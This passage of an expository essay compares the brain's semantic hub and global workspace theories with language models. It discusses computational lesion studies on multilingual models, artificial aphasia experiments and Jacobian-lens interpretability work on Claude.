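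The ATL scores do not show that the hub itself favours a language, because the differences within each group of listeners come from the models. The study's ATL region is also part of the brain's language network, which in the ATL lies mostly along the upper and outer side. So the region probably includes little of the underside, where the fMRI signal is weakest and where much of the evidence places the hub.

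Each group heard only one language, so the study can't show whether a bilingual brain has an anchor, and the researchers leave the effect of second-language proficiency to future work. Researchers could look for an anchor by playing the English version of the story to native English speakers and to Chinese speakers who learned English later. They could then compare how well LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2, given the same English text, predict each group's brain activity. If the Chinese speakers' concepts are anchored in Chinese, Baichuan2's disadvantage should be smaller for them than for the native English speakers.

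## Whether a model has a separate hub that can be damaged

Semantic dementia is the main evidence that the brain has a hub. In this disease, damage centred on one area destroys concepts but spares most other abilities. Researchers can look for a similar part of a language model by setting some of its parameters to zero, which they call a computational lesion. Unlike the disease, a computational lesion is reversible, so they can try many lesions on the same model.

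### Lesions to shared and language-specific parameters

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) lesioned six models, two each from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They then measured how well the damaged models predicted the brain activity of the 112 English, Chinese and French speakers who listened to *The Little Prince*.

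To choose which parameters to zero, the researchers trained each model further on novels in one language at a time, such as *Jane Eyre*, *Les Misérables* and *Dream of the Red Chamber*. For each parameter θ and language L, they calculated an importance score:

I_L(θ) = |θ| × Σ |∂loss_L / ∂θ|.

The loss is the model's error in predicting the next token, and the sum covers all training steps. The derivative measures how much the error changes when the parameter changes slightly. A parameter therefore scores high if it is large and the error is sensitive to it.

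The researchers added up each parameter's scores for the three languages and called the top 1% the shared core. This is a loose test of sharing, because a parameter that scores 10 for English and 0 for the other two languages would rank above one that scores 3 for each, although only the second matters to all three.

For the language-specific lesions, they ranked all parameters by importance within each language and converted the ranks to values P between 0 and 1. The score for English, for example, was

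S(English) = P(English) − max(P(Chinese), P(French)).

A parameter with values of 0.95 for English, 0.40 for Chinese and 0.60 for French scores 0.35. A parameter with 0.99 for every language scores 0, so this group excludes parameters that are equally important to all three languages. The researchers again zeroed the top 1%, and in both kinds of lesion they selected that 1% separately within each layer and each type of component.

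Zeroing the shared core lowered the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by an average of 60.32% across the whole brain. A correlation of 0.10, for example, would fall to about 0.04. The effect was weaker for French listeners than for the other two groups. The losses were greatest in temporal and lower frontal regions, but the undamaged models also predicted activity best in the language network, so the correlation had more room to fall there.

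As a control, the researchers zeroed randomly chosen parameters. They argue that this makes it less likely that the core lesion's effects came only from general damage, but accept that it doesn't settle the question. Most randomly chosen parameters are far less important than those in the core, so a random lesion of the same size does less harm to the model. A fairer control would lesion other parameters in a way that harms the model's text prediction equally. The researchers suggest this comparison, as well as varying the size of the lesion.

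The language-specific lesions had smaller and more selective effects. In the Mistral model, the researchers' example, each lesion did the most harm to predictions for native speakers of the matching language. The English and French lesions also affected predictions for English and French listeners more than those for Chinese listeners. The researchers conclude that most of the processing is shared, with smaller specialisations for each language.

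Some of this selectivity follows from how the researchers chose the parameters. Zeroing parameters that matter mainly for English should make a model worse at English, and Guo, Wu and Yiu found that models predict brain activity less well in languages they handle poorly. The result still supports part of the comparison, because it shows that a multilingual model has language-specific parameters that contribute to its match with the brain. But it can't show whether the shared processing happens in the middle layers, because the researchers damaged every layer equally.

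### How the shared lesion differs from semantic dementia

In the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the shared lesion raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is

e^(−average of log p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 6.75 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 6.75 equally likely tokens. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all the same probability would have a perplexity of about 150,000. The lesioned model did far worse than that, because it gave the correct tokens much less than an equal share of the probability.

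Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues (2017), in *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition*, describe semantic dementia as progressive but relatively selective, whereas the shared lesion had neither property.

| | Semantic dementia | Shared lesion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location of damage | Centred on the ATL on both sides | 1% of the parameters in every layer |
| Speech or text | Fluent, with trouble finding words | Prediction worse than guessing in the Qwen2.5 model |
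| Grammar | Mostly intact | Worse in all three languages |
| Course | Gradual, with specific knowledge lost first | A single level of damage |
| Knowledge of things | Lost across words, pictures and sounds | Not tested |

To test what the lesioned model could still represent, Cui and colleagues trained small programs to read four properties of a sentence from the model's hidden states: its length, the depth of its grammatical structure, its main parts, and whether two joined clauses had been swapped. Scores fell in all three languages, most for the main parts and the swapped clauses. These tests mainly measure grammar, which patients largely keep, and none measures whether the model can still tell a goat from a dog.

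The researchers also took all their hidden states from the last layer, where a model has returned to a particular language. There they measured how well the three languages separated, using the silhouette coefficient:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a state's average distance from other states in its own language and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other language. If a is 4 and b is 7, s is 0.43, which is about the average that the researchers found in the undamaged Qwen2.5 model. The shared lesion reduced it to 0.06, so the languages almost completely overlapped.

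This overlap doesn't mean the languages shared more meaning, because states can also overlap when they lose most of their content. A test for a hub would look at the middle layers instead and check whether translations were still closer to each other than to unrelated sentences.

The shared lesion also left about 40% of the average correlation with brain activity intact, even though the Qwen2.5 model could no longer predict text. This may be because even meaningless hidden states differ from word to word. So part of a model's match with the brain seems not to depend on anything like understanding.

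### What a fair parallel would require

A lesioned model would have to lose specific facts before general ones, as patients with semantic dementia do. *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* (2025) tried to reproduce this order in linear networks, which are much simpler than language models.

A fair experiment could use a model that accepts pictures, sounds and text in several languages. The researchers would choose several hundred things that vary in how familiar and typical they are. Using only pictures, they would find the middle-layer units that the model needs to recognise these things, and leave out any that it needs just as much for grammar or arithmetic. They would then damage the remaining units in small steps and test the model with words and sounds.

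If a lesion damages a hub, the model should fail to recognise the same things from pictures as from words. Suppose it fails to recognise 40% of things from pictures and 40% from words. If the failures were independent, it would fail both tests for 16% of things (0.4 × 0.4). If pictures and words depend on the same damaged representations, the overlap should be closer to 40%. Researchers would have to compare equally familiar things, because the model may fail both tests on rare things for other reasons.

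They would also need two comparison lesions. One would raise perplexity by the same amount without targeting concepts, to rule out general damage. The other would affect only the part of the model that processes pictures, and should leave its understanding of words intact. Giving the model the first letter of an answer would help to distinguish lost concepts from a failure to select the right word, as it does with patients.

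The closest experiments so far appear to be attempts to imitate aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers lesioned attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens. They used a classifier that recognises aphasic language to guide their search for suitable heads. In seven models, they looked for lesions that caused aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia or Wernicke's aphasia on a task about Cinderella and another about a sandwich. They succeeded in 38 of the 42 combinations of model, task and aphasia type, compared with 25 when they lesioned individual parameters instead.

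Broca's aphasia mainly disrupts grammar, whereas people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. Lesions can therefore affect grammar and meaning to different degrees, although the shared lesion of Cui and colleagues did not. However, the search was specifically for heads that would produce each set of symptoms. Its success shows that such heads exist, but not that the model's concepts depend on them. A model with intact concepts could also write incoherent text because it can't put them into words.

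*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared the effects of damaging a model's attention and its feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. Damage to the feed-forward parts made the text vague, formulaic or prone to drift from the prompt, while damage to attention caused different symptoms. The vagueness is somewhat like semantic dementia, in which patients fall back on general words. But every layer has a feed-forward part, so this result would link concepts to one type of component throughout the model rather than to a hub in the middle. The researchers don't claim that their models have clinical aphasia.

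Some newer models have parts that are more like separate brain regions. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token activates only some groups of parameters, called experts. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compared the effects of damaging such experts with clinical types of aphasia. Researchers could look for a hub in the same way, by testing whether the same experts are needed to recognise a thing from a picture, from a sound and from words in several languages.

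### One brain region or a range of layers

Many signals in the brain don't need to pass through the ATL, which is why patients with semantic dementia can still repeat digits and find their way around. In a standard transformer, every token passes through every layer, so removing the middle layers would disrupt much more than concepts.

A hub could still exist within those layers, because a layer adds to the hidden state and doesn't replace it:

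h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f(ℓ),

where f(ℓ) is the contribution of layer ℓ. Suppose that the first entry of a hidden state represents an animal and the second represents whether a noun is plural. A layer that adds (2, 0) changes the animal and passes the grammar on unchanged. Setting the first entry to zero would then remove the concept but spare the grammar, as damage to a hub should. A model's hub would in this case consist of certain directions in the space of hidden states, and researchers could miss it if they lesioned whole layers.

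Neuroscientists found the brain's proposed hub partly because cells with related functions are close together, so a disease that spreads through neighbouring tissue can affect one function more than others. Most parameters in a language model have no comparable neighbours. The order of the entries in a hidden state is arbitrary, so damaging a block of adjacent entries would not imitate the loss of a patch of cortex.

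### Spokes, feedback and sensory experience

The early and late layers are a poor match for the spokes, although MIT's account of the semantic hub hypothesis compares the early layers to spokes. Each spoke handles its own kind of information, but in a text model English and Chinese share the same early and late layers. The language-specific parameters that Cui and colleagues studied are closer to spokes in this respect, but they are spread over the whole model because the researchers selected them in every layer.

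The nearest thing to a spoke is an image encoder attached to a trained language model, as in LLaVA. It too handles one kind of input, and damaging it need not affect the understanding of text. But it sends information to the language model and receives none back, so the word "zebra" in a prompt doesn't activate it. In the brain theory, the word can reactivate what a person knows about how zebras look, and the visual spoke contributes to understanding it.

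The order of learning also differs. The image encoder's output had to fit into a space the model had already learned from text, whereas the hub in Rogers and colleagues' network learned from visual and verbal information together. Chameleon also learned from both together, so it is a better parallel in this respect, but its visual spoke is less separate.

The hub and spokes exchange activity in both directions, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. But Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a network without loops can reproduce a looping one for as many steps as it has layers. The network of Rogers and colleagues ran for only seven steps in each training trial, and even a small Llama-2 model has 32 layers. Its later layers could in principle reproduce the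 repeated exchanges between hub and spokes, but the design doesn't require them to.

A language model also has a limited form of feedback, because it reads the text it has just written. This lets information from the last layer return to the first, but most of it is lost. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, while a hidden state in the smallest Llama-2 model consists of 4,096 numbers. Later tokens can also use attention to retrieve earlier hidden states, but each layer can only retrieve them from the layers below it, so information can return to a lower layer only as text.

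A language model may also not separate semantic control, the selection of knowledge for a task, from the knowledge itself. In simulations by Jackson and colleagues, networks did best when the task signal stayed out of the hub, but in a language model the question and its subject pass through the same layers. Training may still keep them apart, since Lindsey and colleagues could change the task, the concept and the language separately in Claude 3.5 Haiku. How closely the brain follows the simulations is also uncertain. In a later review, Jackson and colleagues say it is not yet clear how the ATL works with other regions to retrieve information that suits the context.

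A text model also has no sensory experience. People learn about oranges partly by tasting and peeling them, whereas a text model has only what people have written about them. A lesion in a text model therefore could not reproduce the advantage that patients with semantic dementia have with pictures over words, even if it closely resembled the disease in other ways.

### A global workspace instead of a hub

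Gurnee and colleagues, who work on Anthropic's Claude models, compare language models with a different theory of the brain, the global workspace theory. Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988 to explain why we are aware of only a small part of what our brains do. According to the theory, specialised systems for functions such as vision and movement work largely separately and without awareness. When information enters a common workspace, all these systems can use it, and the person can talk about it and reason with it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. It places the workspace in neurons with long connections, which are found throughout the brain but are most common in frontal, parietal and higher temporal areas.

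A brain could have both a semantic hub and a global workspace, because the two theories explain different things. The hub combines what a person knows about oranges, while the workspace makes the thought of an orange available when that person is deciding what to buy.

To look for a workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers developed a variant of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the hidden state would affect the last layer's states at the same position and at later positions. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts, which gave a table J for each layer, and then computed

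p(token | h) = softmax(O J h),

leaving out a step that rescales J h. The ordinary logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing. The Jacobian lens identifies words that the model is inclined to use at some point, even if it isn't about to write them. The researchers call the states that one can build from a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

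One experiment used passages in Spanish and other languages. The researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and asked Claude about a Spanish passage. Claude said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when the researchers had inserted a French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

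The hub-and-spoke model gives no particular reason to expect this result. If Claude used a single representation of the passage's language for every task, replacing that representation should also have changed the language Claude wrote in. A global workspace explains the difference, because routine tasks such as continuing a text don't have to use the workspace.

The theory also predicts that many processes can use the same information. The researchers swapped the direction for one concept with that for another, such as France with China, and asked the model about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers. This is some evidence that different processes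 use the same representation, but the method failed in almost half the trials even at the higher strength.

In the experiment most relevant to the hub-and-spoke model, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each token across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words Claude was about to write, so that the removal would affect its reasoning and not just its choice of the next word. Claude remained fluent. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge, judging whether sentences were grammatical, and finding the odd one out. It did much worse on analogies, translation, trivia questions without suggested answers, and questions that required several steps of reasoning.

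This lesion is much more selective than the one by Cui and colleagues, but it doesn't resemble semantic dementia either. Patients with semantic dementia have trouble sorting things into categories, so they should find odd-one-out questions difficult. Claude seems to have kept much of its knowledge but lost some of its ability to use it, which is more like semantic aphasia. The parallel is loose, since Claude's problems with reasoning and translation may have other causes.

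When the researchers extracted Claude's representation of a concept, typically only 6 to 7% of its variance was in the J-space. Replacing that part with the corresponding part for another concept put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest, adjusted to the same strength, did so in only 5%. Claude therefore relies on the J-space part when it names a concept, but the rest could still contain the kind of detailed knowledge that a hub would hold.

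The workspace comparison also helps explain why writing out its reasoning helps a model. After the lesion, Claude did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers think the written text replaces some of what Claude would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. The semantic hub theory explains little of this, because it concerns lasting knowledge rather than the intermediate results of a calculation.

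A workspace should also have a limited capacity. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the Jacobian lens detected only about six of them at a time across the layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, the lens soon detected nearly all 80 words on the list, including some that Claude had not yet read. The researchers think Claude was representing the category rather than remembering each word. A semantic hub could explain the category result, because it also represents related things similarly.

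Dehaene and Naccache find the overall similarity striking but describe several differences. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of Claude's processing. Claude also lacks a body, a lasting memory of events, and the loops that sustain activity in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues add that transformers have no clearly separate input systems competing for access to the workspace. Much as with the hub-and-spoke model, the central part of the global workspace has a plausible counterpart in a language model, but the specialised parts around it do not.

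It is also unclear how widely the findings apply. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space was most like a workspace from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. According to axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the critic Hoel reports that applying Anthropic's own code to open-weight models reveals no clear division into early, workspace and late layers. However, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes a replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model.

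The Jacobian lens also finds only concepts that a single token can name, so it would find a workspace made of words even if the model also used other kinds of representation. This limits what the lens can show about a hub, which should favour neither words nor pictures. Researchers could test for a hub outside the J-space by removing the part of Claude's animal representations that lies there, roughly 93%. If that part holds Claude's knowledge of animals, Claude should fail odd-one-out questions about them, whether they are shown in pictures or named in English or Chinese, but still answer questions about tools and write grammatical sentences.
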